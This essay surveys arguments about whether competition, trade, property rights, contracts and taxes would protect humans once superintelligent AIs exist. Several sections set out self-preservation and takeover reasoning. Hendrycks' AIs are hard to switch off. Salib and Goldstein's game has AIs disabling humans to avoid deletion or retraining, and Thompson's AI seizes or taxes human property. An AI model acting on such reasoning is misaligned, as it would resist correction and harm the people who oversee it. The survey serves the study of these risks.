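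Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a broader claim without a formal model of an economy. Natural selection can occur without genes whenever three conditions set out by the geneticist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals differ, later ones tend to resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Web browsers meet these conditions, since developers copied the features that made Chrome popular while Internet Explorer fell out of use. AI systems can meet them even without exact copying, because a firm that trains a new model from scratch still reuses the designs, data and training methods that worked before. A checked master copy would therefore not interrupt this kind of inheritance.

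Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose two AI systems do equally good work, but one is easy to switch off and the other is so entangled in its owner's business that removing it would be a nuisance. More copies of the second will be running in ten years. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" will also earn more than one told "don't break the law", because it has all the same options and a few more. If some developers build considerate systems, others will build less considerate ones and take their customers.

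Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself the game, and language models acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. This history shows that buyers will give up transparency for better performance, but not that they prefer systems that work against their interests.

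In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich address that gap by replying that people control selection among AIs, and people can see ahead and choose what they want, as animal breeders do. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people bred dogs from them by keeping the tame ones. Buyers of AI could likewise favour docility and obedience, even in a ruthless market. A forum essay with the same title also discusses a more sweeping reassurance from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says that AIs need no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. LeCun's point is about how AIs began, while Hendrycks is concerned with what competition would do to them afterwards.

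Ely and Szentes's model is in effect a test of the domestication reply. Its buyers prefer docile machines but fail because they cannot quite see which ones are docile. Animal breeders cannot see genes either, yet they get cows that give more milk by measuring yields, even with plenty of error. Unlike the model's firms, breeders have a reason to reject good animals now to improve the herd later. The reply is therefore convincing where somebody is responsible for the whole population of AIs, such as a developer that answers for every copy of its model or a regulator that can recall one. It is weaker where thousands of firms each adapt their own AIs and look only at this year's profit. Breeders also select for what suits themselves, so even a perfectly obedient AI might serve its owner by taking everyone else's customers, land or jobs.

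Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger to human societies if they went feral, reproducing by themselves without human supervision. The two sides disagree about how likely that is. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) returns to the question after three scientists, including the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry, published a paper on it in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

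### Automated firms that trade with one another

A population of firms can face the same pressure as a population of machines. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, companies buy software that can do a manager's job, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, come to deal mainly with one another because nobody else can negotiate as fast, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

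For a long time the public has little to complain about. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods are plentiful and very cheap. This makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since courts judge antitrust cases by whether consumers are worse off. Each company roughly aims to produce as much as possible, but its real objectives are whatever training happened to leave in its software, and not even its board can tell whether it is serving people or keeping them quiet. Once the companies no longer need to keep people quiet, less and less of what they make is for humans. They use up the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen.

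Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. Engineers may lose their jobs before managers, and companies may bypass the banks or the banks may automate. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant, who still arrive even if different people take the lead or someone wanders off and comes back. Making one company's AI safer, or shutting one company down, would therefore not be enough, because a rival would take over its role. In one version, countries with strict rules lose business to those with looser ones and then relax their own. The blogger Scott Alexander had earlier called a self-contained network of companies like this an "ascended economy".

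Several AI safety researchers objected that the story doesn't explain its most important step, which is why automated companies would stop paying their shareholders. In some industries, firms already sell mostly to other firms. A maker of machine tools may never sell to a consumer, but its tools are used to make cars and refrigerators, and its profits go to shareholders who buy such things. An automated company whose software faithfully served its shareholders could likewise trade at full speed with other automated companies, reinvest almost everything, and still pay its shareholders when they asked.

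One answer is that faithfulness comes in degrees. A board may tell its AI manager to stop asking for approval because rivals have already done so and the delays are costing money. Every board might prefer that all of them slowed down, but none can safely do it alone, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might break antitrust law. Over many such decisions, the company drifts away from what anyone wanted. The critics reply that a manager who keeps the owners content from day to day while drifting from their wishes is misaligned, which is the ordinary failure that alignment research tries to prevent. The dispute is partly about what counts as "misaligned", but the practical disagreement is about whether better-aligned AIs would remove the danger by themselves or whether companies and governments would also need to reach agreements.

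The critics also think looking after humans would cost too little to matter in the competition. Suppose everybody earns the same return, most owners reinvest 99% of it, and some people reinvest 95% and live on the rest. By the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, the second group's share of wealth has fallen by about a third, but each of them is thousands of times as rich as before. The big states could also step in, provided they still needed their citizens by then, as they already regulate companies to prevent much smaller harms than human extinction.

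These replies seem strong against the idea that competition by itself would cut off human shareholders, but they do less to show that the air and water would be protected. Nobody owns the oxygen in the atmosphere, so unless a law protected the oxygen itself, companies could deplete it while respecting everyone's property, and shareholders could keep collecting dividends until it ran short.

### What if the things people value don't pay?

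Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers competition over a much longer period and among minds of every kind, including human minds running on computers. He describes two ways evolution could keep producing more intelligent and more complicated things while removing everything that makes them worth having, although many people assume it leads to higher and better forms of life.

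In one scenario, minds that run on computers hire specialised modules to do parts of their thinking, perhaps arithmetic at first, and later planning and judgement. Minds that hire the most efficient modules outcompete the rest. Eventually the whole economy may consist of modules that exchange services. This society would be extremely advanced, but no combination of its modules would resemble a person or feel anything.

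In the other, the competitors remain conscious but stop enjoying themselves. People dance, joke, make art and talk for no particular purpose, and Bostrom suggests that these habits survived partly because they show health and intelligence in ways that are hard to fake. Future agents may have easier ways to prove their abilities, such as certified tests. Dancing would then be a waste of time, and agents who only worked would gradually replace those who kept doing it. Such a world might contain many minds, but their lives would be drudgery.

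Bostrom sees two ways to avoid this. People could prevent purely competitive agents from coming into existence, or change what competition rewards, for example by taxing those agents and subsidising activities that people value. Neither works if only some countries adopt it, because even one group that escapes a ban can multiply, and a country that taxes its most competitive agents will fall behind one that does not. Bostrom therefore argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy is what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a world government, but a set of rules that everyone enforced would also qualify, and plenty of competition could continue under it.

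The argument depends on how much it costs agents to maintain the things people value. If the cost is as small as the critics of Critch's story believe, agents who do nothing but work would gain so slowly that the others would still hold half their original share after the economy had grown about 28 million times over. If the cost is large, humanity would need a singleton fairly soon, and a bad one might be impossible to remove.

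## The case that AIs would gain more by dealing with humans than by taking from them

Even if competition left humans with a small share of the world's wealth, they could live well on it as long as nobody took it from them. Some economists and legal scholars think superintelligent AIs would leave it alone out of self-interest. Their argument works even if the AIs don't care about people, as long as the AIs would lose something by robbing them. The AIs might lose the legal order that protects their own property, the resources a fight would destroy, or whatever humans would have gone on producing.

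### A country to retire in

*Prefer Law To Values* (Hanson, 2009) argues that sharing law with robots matters more than whether they are weak or have the right values. Most of the undergraduates Hanson asked about future robots wanted them weak, stupid and easy to kill, while most of the two dozen experts at a workshop a few days earlier thought robots must have the right values. Hanson compares the question to choosing a country. Someone who had to emigrate would want cheap goods, demand for their skills, and little risk of theft or violence. They would not look for a country of short, sickly people, or study how its inhabitants answer surveys about values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would worry less about demand for their skills, but just as much about theft.

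Humans among vastly more capable machines would be like those retirees. Hanson thinks their "retirement income" from a huge economy could let them live comfortably, though not at the center of that economy, provided that the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans. Presumably the machines could not then weaken humans' protection without weakening their own.

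Hanson's later work on "ems", software copies of particular human brains, suggests how large that income could be. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he roughly estimates that an em economy would double every month, compared with every fifteen years now. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), humans lose their jobs, but those who own capital grow rich about as fast as the economy grows. If their wealth doubled every month, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. People who own nothing would need insurance or charity. But a typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a ten-year retirement for human shareholders would feel like ten thousand years to the ems who had to keep paying them.

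Hanson accepts that values would sometimes matter. An emigrant might dislike neighbours who crowd the same hiking trails, and AIs that wanted land and energy could crowd humans in the same way. A reader of his post made a more basic objection, that if engineers can make robots obey the law, they can presumably also give them other values, such as non-violence.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was an AI with good values that people could prove would last, both in the AI itself and in every system it went on to build. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for each generation to pay the next, under contract, to keep specific loyalties. This may well be easier, but somebody still has to enforce the contracts when the younger party is much stronger. A commenter pointed out that property itself is only a social convention.

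### Why robbing humans might endanger the robbers

The blogger Guive Assadi agrees that property is a convention and bases his case on this. People's belongings are fairly safe because everyone expects everyone else not to take them. If a coalition of AIs robbed humans, each member would learn that a strong group can take everything from a weaker one, and would have to wonder who would be robbed next. Even AIs that nobody robbed would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less.

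Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose wealth comes to about $1 trillion, leaving out federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to withdraw all rights from Alaskans, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that such a theft would destroy trust in property everywhere, though Americans also care about Alaskans. American households own well over $150 trillion, so a loss of confidence that took 1% off the value of property outside Alaska would cost more than the theft brought in.

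The same sum works for AIs. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and robbing them would destroy a fraction d of it. The AIs begin with 1 − h. After the robbery they own everything, but everything is now worth only 1 − d. They come out ahead only if h is greater than d. If robbery would shrink the economy by 5%, humans who own 3% of it are safe, and humans who own 30% are not. Loss of share would therefore make humans safer from theft, and the most tempting time to rob them would come early, while they still owned a lot. (They would also be better able to defend themselves then.)

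The size of d depends largely on whether AIs would see the robbery as a precedent. Assadi's main historical evidence is the Bolsheviks' policy of War Communism between 1918 and 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. According to Trotsky, Lenin predicted that socialism would prevail within half a year and Russia would be the greatest state in the world. Instead the economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from the policy.

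This is weak evidence about the effects of robbing a single group, because the First World War and the civil war caused much of the damage, and the Bolsheviks attacked almost everybody's property. Governments have often dispossessed a minority while the majority's property stayed secure. Assadi replies that the boundary between the targeted group and everyone else can move. The German pastor Martin Niemöller at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

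An Ohioan can easily imagine being treated like an Alaskan, but an AI might not expect to be robbed just because humans were. The AIs with the most reason to expect it would be those that thought newer models would overtake them. An AI that will be obsolete in five years needs a rule that protects the property of the obsolete, so older models might be humans' best allies.

Assadi also argues that large modern societies respect property, even great fortunes, because complex economies don't work otherwise, not because of a human instinct that AIs would lack. Hunter-gatherers commonly made successful hunters hand over their catch, and enforced this with ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder. In his view, an economy run by machines would depend on respect for property just as much, even if humans had nothing to sell.

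### Three rules that could replace the old one

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if AIs can switch to another rule easily enough. He names three alternatives: allowing property only for a single superintelligent AI, only for beings with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only for AIs.

A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear and no use for the existing economy. Such an AI could arise if AI systems improved their own software in an accelerating loop. Assadi uses a model by the researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r for AI has recently been above 1, but AI systems in such a loop would have to work with a fixed stock of chips and produce all their own data. In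 January 2026 he put the probability of such a takeoff at 5–10%. If it is much more likely than that, his argument gives correspondingly less reason to think humans would be safe.

Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate so perfectly that they would not need property rules to keep them from robbing one another. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have secrets or cannot commit themselves to future actions. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce a treaty, but either might hide a back door in it. Assadi also does not think humans would be in danger merely because AIs coordinated better. Amazon coordinates far better than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, yet the man is safe from it. But the man lives under a government stronger than Amazon, and humans might not live under one stronger than the AIs.

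If humans had kept all AIs as slaves, the AIs would have a common cause, and a rule that protects only AIs would be natural. Assadi therefore wants to give AIs property rights and wages. Companies would then have to train AIs that freely chose to repay the cost of making them, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. The repayments would also return some of the AIs' earnings to humans.

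A drawback of his proposal is that it would create AI property owners, who might then save and invest until they held most of the world's wealth.

### How contracts could end a standoff

In *AI rights for human safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want property rights for AIs, but they put trade first. They consider moderately powerful AIs, which humans cannot reliably control but which would run a real risk by starting a war. The AIs' goals differ somewhat from their owners'. Under today's law, a company may delete or retrain an AI whenever it likes, and it has good reason to, because an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is much less valuable than one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disable humans first, which gives humans another reason to act quickly.

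Salib and Goldstein put this into a table. In each cell, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'. The exact numbers are invented.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans can attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, and AIs can attack by permanently disabling humans. If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

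Threatening to punish AIs would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Laws against mistreating AIs might not help either. Suppose the law forbids owners to delete an AI but lets them keep it working for human purposes. AIs will accept this only if it gives them more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans will prefer it to leaving AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Together the two sides need more than 4,000. There is enough for both if a one-sided victory is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999, even though the dilemma still exists at that value. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required a sacrifice every day.

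A peace treaty between humans and AIs would fail because no court would be left to hear the case after one side broke it. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine for a company in return for computing time to use as it pleased, and either party could sue if the other cheated. In the model, each side gains only 3 from such a trade, compared with the 5,000 it could seize by going to war. But trades can be repeated, and after 1,667 of them each side has gained more than it could have seized in a war, which happens only once.

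AIs would also need property rights, since otherwise their owners could confiscate what they earned. They would need tort rights, meaning the right to sue for injuries, since otherwise people could threaten to destroy them unless they worked without pay.

Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of this sum, and remark in a note that including it would generally just mean more trades. That understates the problem. If δ is the value today of a trade that is one round away, as a fraction of the value of a trade now, then an endless series of trades is worth

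3/(1 − δ).

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If each trade is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, no number of trades will be enough. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience, so even patient AIs will keep the peace only if they expect, on average, more than about 1,667 further trades. That many trades would take under five years at one a day, or more than sixteen centuries at one a year.

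The argument also requires that nobody knows which trade will be the last, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If both sides could foresee when human work would become worthless, each would expect the other to attack by then and want to strike sooner.

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, both sides might attack out of fear. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, it is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will attack is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, it is the better choice until that chance reaches five in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, before AIs become dangerous, to show good faith by giving something up. But they would refuse AIs the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private, because any of these could upset the balance of power.

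Assadi objects that all this assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. Salib and Goldstein admit their scheme fails if AIs don't. AIs could still buy land or chips from humans, but only until they had bought everything they could use. Salib and Goldstein hope human work will stay valuable as long as AIs are short of something humans don't need, such as specialised chips. If AIs were instead short of energy, which humans also need, they would have a reason to let people starve.

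### How much would an AI take if nobody could punish it?

Contracts protect people only while somebody can enforce them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) removes humans' protections in stages to see what is left. He imagines a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips, in a world where humans own the zinc.

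In the first model, a government can still punish the AI. The AI buys zinc if it expects to be punished for stealing it, and it will expect this only if humans lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. Small thefts go unpunished, which Thompson compares to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect policing would cost too much. The comparison is less reassuring if the AI plans ahead, because it could take everything in portions that were each too small to be worth a fight, unless humans were willing to punish the first few thefts at a loss.

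In the second model, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs live nearby, and humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can steal everything, or it can "skim" and leave enough that people stay. Let S be what it gets in a year when it steals everything, T what it gets by skimming, and s what it gets in each later year after people have left. It skims if

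δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ is now the value it places on next year's zinc relative to this year's. The right-hand side is the extra zinc it could grab today, and the left-hand side is the discounted loss that follows. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 20, the AI skims as long as it values next year's zinc at 75% or more of this year's.

Humans in this model never get paid, because the AI always does better by skimming from them than by buying from them; they only lose less than they otherwise would. The threat of leaving is also weak for people whose wealth is in farmland or houses, and it disappears if the AIs collude.

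In the third model, humans have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity. If the AI takes everything, people stop producing much, and it has less to take next year. The condition is the same as before, except that s is now the small amount that robbed people still produce. A patient AI therefore taxes people instead. It might even promise a fixed tax rate so that they produce more.

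Thompson expects superintelligent AIs to be patient, because they can back themselves up and need not die. Some safety researchers propose building AIs with only short-term goals, but he warns that this could backfire by removing this reason for restraint.

In the last model, the AI can take from humans only once, so it has no reason to protect next year's production. Humans respond by producing only what they need to survive. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. If it is too impatient to pay now for zinc later, it ignores humans, and they live at subsistence. Thompson adapts this model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. He calls it the bleakest case, although in his payoffs people the AI pays in advance do better than people it taxes.

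He concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions to hold together:

- humans cannot credibly punish the AI;
- they cannot escape to a rival;
- the AI cares too little about the future.

If any of these fails, the AI stops short of taking everything, though it may still take nearly everything. Thompson says the reasoning about taxes applies equally to slavery, since a patient AI that owned people would give them food, schooling and medical care if doing so raised the value of what it extracted from them. In his models, people have some protection against losing their subsistence, but only if the AI wants their work.

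### What if human output isn't worth having?

The AI in Thompson's third model can get zinc only from people who mine it. Suppose instead that it could seize the mine and run it with machines that produce 50 a year. With the earlier numbers, stealing would bring in 100 this year and 50 every year after, while taxing would bring in 40 a year, so stealing would be better however patient the AI was. In general, patience protects humans only if the AI gets more by taxing them than by using their property itself.

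Thompson argues in a note that a superintelligent AI would have better uses for its processing power than mining zinc. That may be true, but the AI could build simpler machines for the job. The value of human work would then depend on whether people could mine the zinc more cheaply than those machines, and the models are built on the assumption that human work has value.

Payment in advance has the same problem, because humans can refuse to mine zinc but cannot withhold the ground it lies in. The chance to escape also loses its value, because rival AIs would not compete for people who produced nothing they wanted. Punishment could still work if humans were strong enough to inflict it.

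Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that humans might pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could offer such an AI.

Two protections do survive without human work. One is Assadi's precedent, and the other is the cost of a fight. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. More generally, if AIs would win with probability p and the war would destroy a fraction c of everything, humans can own up to

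1 − p(1 − c)

of the world before war becomes worthwhile for AIs. If AIs had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy 1% of everything, humans could safely own almost 2%. That might be enough to make everybody rich. But the safe share shrinks towards nothing as victory becomes more certain and less destructive. If AIs are certain to win, the formula reduces to the earlier comparison between h and d.

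Humans might increase the share they can safely keep by making war more damaging to AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple world production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people. The system would have to be hard to tamper with, because an AI clever enough to win a war might disable it first.

If many AIs distrusted one another, they could lose less by leaving a small human share alone than by setting off a wider fight over property. If one AI dominated everything, it would have no rivals to alarm and might take the human share with very little loss to itself, so people's safety would depend on that AI's goals.

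### Would a peaceful decline be a moral loss?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AIs to acquire most of the world's wealth and power gradually and peacefully. He has argued in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that AIs with legal rights would usually do better by trading and compromising than by fighting. More unusually, he doubts that the decline in humans' share would be bad in itself.

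Barnett compares AIs gaining wealth and power from humans to one generation succeeding another. Every generation loses its wealth and power to people with different values, who may do things their great-grandparents would have found appalling, yet few people call this a catastrophe. AIs might also have preferences and experiences, and he sees no good reason to count these for less just because AIs are not human. He does not think human control would guarantee a good future, since people mostly spend their wealth on themselves and their families. He also argues that delaying AI would do harm, because people alive today might die before AI could produce the medicine that would save them.

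The comparison with generations leaves out consciousness. People can normally take for granted that their grandchildren will be conscious, but nobody knows whether AIs would be. Salib and Goldstein describe the science of consciousness as still young. Its competing theories tie consciousness to how information flows, to quantum effects in living brains, or to having a body. On some of these theories, AIs could own nearly everything without experiencing anything, so the wealth humans had handed to them could do them no good.

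Barnett could answer that ignorance is a reason for caution in both directions, because keeping AIs as property could be a wrong on an enormous scale if they are conscious. That is a serious point, but humans who wrongly denied AIs property could grant it later, even though they could not undo the harm done in the meantime. If they instead let unfeeling machines acquire most of the world, they would probably have no way to get it back. People therefore have a reason to keep a substantial share until they understand more about AI minds, even if they would be glad to give it up to beings who could enjoy it.

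## The case that taxes, public funds and shared ownership could change the outcome

The governments that enforce property and contracts also collect taxes. If human work earned nothing and human savings fell behind, a state could still take part of what the machines produced and give it to people, or the public could own some of the machines. People would be safe without having to compete in the market, provided that governments were willing and able to act.

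The recent debate among economists began with a worry about rich humans. In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel assume that every AI belongs to some person and ask which people would end up owning the capital.

### Why inequality used to correct itself

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn more on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. To explain why, they describe a desert in which a few families own every oasis. Any one family gains by digging another well. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, they earn less in total, although they have far more water to sell, and everyone else benefits.

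Capital has so far been a complement to labour. As the rich accumulated more machines, returns fell and wages rose. Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Accumulating capital raises its owners' share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which puts the American figure firmly below 1. They add that if capital could already replace workers freely, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

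Under full automation, robots would no longer need human workers, so they would stay useful as they multiply, and nearly all income would go to their owners. If every American held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth already is, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. The coefficient would probably be higher, because shares would gain more than houses, and share ownership is more concentrated than wealth overall. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 as an illustration. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

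Inequality would settle at such a level only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The rich have usually saved at higher rates and earned higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, and the growth of private markets may widen such gaps. Without the old correction, any lasting difference in saving or returns would compound without limit. Heirs who squander a fortune today can get a job, but in an automated economy they and their descendants would have nothing to rebuild it with.

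Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop this. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, since about half of what people leave is money they had meant to spend themselves. They also consider making the rich spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. When Patel introduced the essay, he wrote that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution.

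### Who would really pay a tax on capital?

Albrecht, in a reply published on 8 January 2026, thinks workers would bear the tax for as long as people still had jobs. People invest in machines only if the return after tax compensates them for waiting. Suppose they need 4% and the state takes half of what capital earns. Machines then have to earn 8% before tax, so people build fewer of them, until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. With less equipment, workers produce less and their wages fall.

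In a simple textbook economy where capital earns a third of all income and never wears out, this tax would eventually cut wages by 29%. Giving workers all the revenue would make up only about 60% of their loss. Albrecht argues that easier automation makes things worse, because firms cut back more sharply on taxed capital. Savers couldn't escape a worldwide tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still escape it by spending their money instead of investing it.

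This depends on how much people cut their saving when returns fall. Someone who accumulates wealth for its own sake, or who already has more than they can spend, may keep saving at a lower return. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* presents a model in which the best long-run policy is to tax capital more heavily than labour and pay the difference to workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the American system already favours capital over labour, and increasingly so. Some shift towards taxing capital might therefore help workers, even if a very large one would hurt them.

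Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income would ever reach zero. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people, or capital would have to keep earning more than it costs no matter how much of it there was. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete. If a chip loses 30% of its value each year and investors want a 3% return on top, the chip has to earn 33% of its value that year.

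That is a weaker obstacle than it looks. If next year's chip does the same work for 30% less, the old chip loses 30% of its price, but the same investment now buys 43% more computing. Total capacity can keep growing even though each machine loses its value quickly. Trammell and Patel also claim something weaker than perfect interchangeability between capital and labour. In a note that is dated the day after Albrecht's reply but does not mention him, they define full automation as a state in which abundant capital could produce everything people value, or a close substitute for it. Under that definition, people might still work, and wages might be very high. thezvi is less patient with Albrecht, and asks why anyone would study how capital substitutes for labour in a world where capital has already replaced labour.

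### How heavily could a state tax machines that build machines?

Once nobody earns wages, a capital tax can no longer reduce them, but it slows growth by discouraging saving. Today, saving less makes a country poorer than it would have been, but long-run growth comes mainly from better technology. If capital is the only input, saving less lowers the long-run growth rate itself. Trammell and Patel concede this and say the tax would be much more inefficient than it is now, but still worth having.

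The size of the effect follows from the growth formula for owners whose satiation, γ, is 1. Suppose the state takes a fraction τ of all returns and the recipients spend what they get. Capital then grows at the rate

(1 − τ)r − ρ,

where r is the return and ρ is the owners' impatience. With a return of 20% and an impatience of 2%, an untaxed economy grows at 18% a year, and one that taxes away half of all returns grows at 8%. After thirty years the first is 221 times its original size and the second only 11 times.

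A government that is thinking of the people who will depend on it later may therefore want a low rate. In this model, revenue T years from now is proportional to

τ · e^(−τrT),

which is greatest when τ = 1/(rT). To collect as much as possible in ten years' time, the state should take half of all returns. To collect as much as possible in a century, it should take 5%.

Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), likewise treat taxing autonomous AIs as a harvesting problem. A fishing fleet that catches too much this year leaves too few fish to breed, and the right catch depends on how much the fishers value later years. Korinek and Lockwood expect the problem of taxing AIs to arise in the second of two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers but humans still account for most consumption, so governments can replace taxes on wages with taxes on consumption.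 In the second, AIs themselves absorb a growing share of resources, which a tax on human consumption doesn't reach.

Several economists replied to Trammell and Patel by arguing for a consumption tax. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, does not discourage saving, because the tax is the same whether someone spends now or later. In a note for economists added on 3 January, Trammell and Patel accept this but object that capital would still end up in very few hands, and that its owners would have power as well as money. thezvi adds that AIs do not consume in the usual sense, so the tax would fall on humans while AI owners went on accumulating.

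### Cash, capital, computing power or a public fund?

A state that raised the money would still have to decide what to give people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives everybody cash and leaves the machines with their owners. A sovereign wealth fund owns capital on the public's behalf and may pay a dividend. "Universal basic capital" gives each person shares of their own. (Free public services are a further option, much like basic income except that the state does the shopping.)

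Their list leaves out grants of computing power. OpenAI comes close to this idea when it argues, according to The Decoder, that people need access to AI to take part in the economy, much as they need literacy or electricity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate.

| What people get | Who holds the asset | Can people sell it? | How could they lose it? | What it protects |
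|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Private owners | No, though they might borrow against future payments | A budget vote | Income |
| A public wealth fund | The state | No | The legislature cuts the dividend or spends the fund | Income, collective ownership and some collective control |
| Grants of capital | Each citizen | Yes, unless the law forbids it | Sale, new taxes or expropriation | Income and ownership, plus control if the shares carry votes |
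| Grants of computing power | Usually whoever runs the data centre | Only if the grant allows resale | The operator changes the terms or switches it off | Access to AI, and income if somebody will rent the capacity |

Cash payments are the easiest form of support to stop. Trammell and Ho do not think this makes such support unworkable, since every developed country already supports many people whose labour it does not value highly, above all the elderly. But the elderly vote, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day, whereas owners of robots do not expect to become ordinary humans without capital.

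People could use their cash to buy shares, so the state needs a reason to give them shares directly. One reason is that many people would save too little because they formed their habits when they could always earn a wage. Another is that concentrated ownership is dangerous to everybody, including people who ignored that danger when they sold their shares for too little. A large fund can also make investments that are closed to small savers.

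Letting people sell their capital brings back the problem of patience, which also arises in Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal to forbid the sale of land to AIs. Whether or not people could sell it, a particular chip would lose half its value in two years at 30% annual depreciation, so a useful grant would have to be a share of total computing capacity, renewed as the hardware changed.

To show how far control could go, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a device that can shut down some valuable piece of equipment. Citizens could then switch off capital much as striking workers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho admit the idea may sound cartoonish and that destruction mechanisms in vital infrastructure would carry immense risks.

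### Two kinds of public fund

In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund, along with other ideas that OpenAI calls "early and exploratory". The fund would hold shares in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI. It would give every citizen a stake, including those with no investments, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI also suggested relying more on taxes on capital, including higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income (Fortune, 2026).

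OpenAI did not specify where the fund would get its first assets. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points to Altman's earlier suggestion that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own half of each company after about 28 years.

Socialists argue that AI already belongs partly to the public, because the public made it. Senator Bernie Sanders says in Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* that AI's foundation is "the collective knowledge of humanity" and the creative work of tens of millions of people. On this view, a dividend is a return on something people own rather than a share of somebody else's success, and people should also have a vote on how companies use AI.

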